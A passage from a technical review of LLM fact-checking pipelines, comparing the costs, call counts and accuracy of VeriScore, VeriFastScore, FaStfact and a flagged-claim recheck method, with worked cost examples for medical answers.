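GPT-5.4 grouped the most claims together and so saved the most on verification. But its extraction and grouping cost more than the $15.82 needed to verify every atomic claim separately, so the whole pipeline was more expensive. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, kept nearly all of its 35.3% saving. However, snippets written directly by GPT-OSS-20B raised GPT-5.4's F1 by 0.055 relative to atomic claims, while those written directly by GPT-5.4 raised it by 0.099.

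Grouping claims increased the number of calls on short texts. A pipeline with atomic claims makes one extraction call per text and one verifier call per claim, and grouping adds another call per text. Nearly all the HealthFC texts are single sentences with one or two claims. Grouping them added 750 calls and avoided only 255 verifier calls, so the total rose 27.1%, from 1,826 to 2,321. The total rose 14.5% on MedHallu but fell 64.7% on the long answers in the main collection. Grouping reduces the total only if it removes more than one claim per text. Writing snippets directly avoids the extra call and reduced the total on all three collections, by 17% to 60%.

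Grouping claims could save more in a pipeline that sends a long source with every claim, because the verifier calls in this study contained no source. In the worked example, grouping 20 claims into 9 snippets would roughly halve the $172.80 cost. But if one call already returns all the verdicts, grouping doesn't reduce the number of verifier calls and would probably cost more than it saves.

### One call for claims and verdicts

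*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) speeds up VeriScore, the method that extracts only verifiable claims, by merging its steps. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 web searches and 23 verdict calls. VeriFastScore, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, takes the whole answer and about 4,000 tokens of search results and outputs every claim with its verdict in a single call. The table gives the average time per answer in seconds.

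| Method | Web search | Extraction and verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 | 83.0 | 104.4 |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 | 9.5 | 23.0 |

By these averages, extraction and verification became 8.7 times faster and the whole process 4.5 times faster. The paper reports 9.9 and 6.6 times, possibly because it averages the speed-ups of individual answers. VeriScore ran its calls one after another, so running them in parallel would have narrowed the gap without changing any verdicts.

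The timings don't include preparation. Training took one to two days on four A100 GPUs. The researchers also ran VeriScore on about 9,000 answers to produce training and test examples, which would take around 250 hours if done one answer at a time.

VeriFastScore is faster than VeriScore but less accurate if VeriScore's output is the standard. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave 17.6% a different verdict and missed 15%. The two methods' scores for individual answers correlated at 0.80. VeriScore also makes mistakes, so VeriFastScore may be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

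The paper's first author also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore extracted from 21 answers. None were invented, and about 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In three quarters of those errors, VeriFastScore accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake in a medical answer. It missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of these it listed claims only from the last few sentences, so an error near the start of a long answer could go unchecked.

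VeriFastScore has to find web evidence before it has any claims, so it searches with whole sentences from the answer. These searches returned only 17% of the pages that VeriScore found by searching with claims. When VeriFastScore was given VeriScore's evidence, the correlation was 0.87, although the test answers were partly different. A team with a fixed source wouldn't need the search, which takes more than half of VeriFastScore's time. But it would have to test whether a model trained on short search results can check an answer against a contract or a medicine leaflet.

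Models of the time needed this training. GPT-4o, given three examples in its prompt, reached a correlation of only 0.33 and found no claims in 29% of the answers. A late-2026 model may well manage the combined task without this training. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version to return only a score, to save more time, but abandoned it after it reached 45% accuracy on the test answers.

### Skipping claims the model is sure about

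In *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the extractor reads several sentences at once and labels each claim from its own knowledge. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, the pipeline skips the evidence search and the separate verdict for that claim.

For an answer with *N* sentences and *M* claims, VeriScore needs *N* + *M* model calls. FaStfact needs

*N*/*w* + *pM*,

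where *w* is the number of sentences the extractor reads at once and *p* is the share of claims that still need evidence. If the extractor reads all 14 sentences together and a third of the 23 claims need evidence, about 9 calls replace 37. In tests on answers from 13 models, FaStfact skipped between 58% and 78% of the claims on average, depending on the model.

FaStfact used 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. Its average score differed from the human score by 0.012, compared with 0.107 for VeriScore. However, the annotators produced the human score by correcting FaStfact's claims and verdicts, which favors FaStfact. The average also hides larger errors, such as on biographies, where FaStfact's score was 0.677 and the human score was 0.522. Wan and colleagues varied the number of sentences per extraction call but didn't compare results with and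 without skipping, so the effect of skipping on accuracy is unclear.

This shortcut is unsuitable for checking faithfulness because it tests claims against the model's memory instead of the source. A model may assign high confidence to the claim that four 500 mg tablets a day are safe, since this is true of some common painkillers, and the check would then skip the leaflet, which allows only three.

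A safer version would have a cheap model read the source first. In the worked example, GPT-6 Luna could extract and check all 20 claims for 0.1 cents, and GPT-6 Sol could recheck the four least certain ones for 0.9 cents. Together they would cost half as much as using Sol throughout. A small entailment classifier like HallDetect's could also do the first check. The second check would still miss any mistake the cheap model made with confidence.

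### Rechecking only the flagged claims

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) ran a second check only on claims that the first check had flagged. They had AI agents rewrite 51 research papers from short summaries and compared the results with the originals. GPT-5.4 extracted the claims in each section and labeled them supported, neutral or contradictory. A coding agent then rechecked all the claims labeled contradictory in a single run, with access to the original paper's text, tables and code.

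The researchers examined 97 of the remaining serious contradictions and found that 96% were real. They didn't estimate how many contradictions the first check had missed, because finding every error by hand would have taken too much work. The second check can't find them either, since it covers only the flagged claims.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker flagged 170, of which 80 were unsupported, and missed another 20 unsupported claims. If a second check of the flagged claims clears 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the real errors, precision rises from 47% to 81%, while recall falls from 80% to 76%. This could be a good trade for a team overwhelmed by false alarms. A pharmacist, who has more to fear from missed errors, would do better to also recheck accepted claims about doses.

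### The cost of extraction and human review

Some published figures leave out the work of extracting claims. Iqbal and colleagues report in their summary savings of 24% to 73% in verifier calls, which don't include extraction, although their total costs do. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting multiplies the cost by two to four. This matches the number of claims per sentence, so it probably leaves out extraction too.

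None of these studies includes the time people would spend acting on the results. Iqbal and colleagues also tested a verifier that searches for evidence and gives no verdict when it is unsure. With a strict confidence threshold, its F1 on the test set was 0.552, compared with 0.491 for the ordinary verifier, but it left 39% of the snippets unjudged, and in a hospital someone would still have to check those.

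Human review can easily cost more than the model calls. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends one minute on each flagged claim, or $1 per flag. If the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, an answer with 20 supported claims produces 0.6 false alarms on average, which cost $0.60 to review. Extracting the claims and checking them all in one verdict call costs about $0.02. Using one call per claim costs $0.17, but the extra $0.15 or so would be worth spending if it reduced the false-alarm rate from 3% to 2%, because that would save $0.20 of the reviewer's time.
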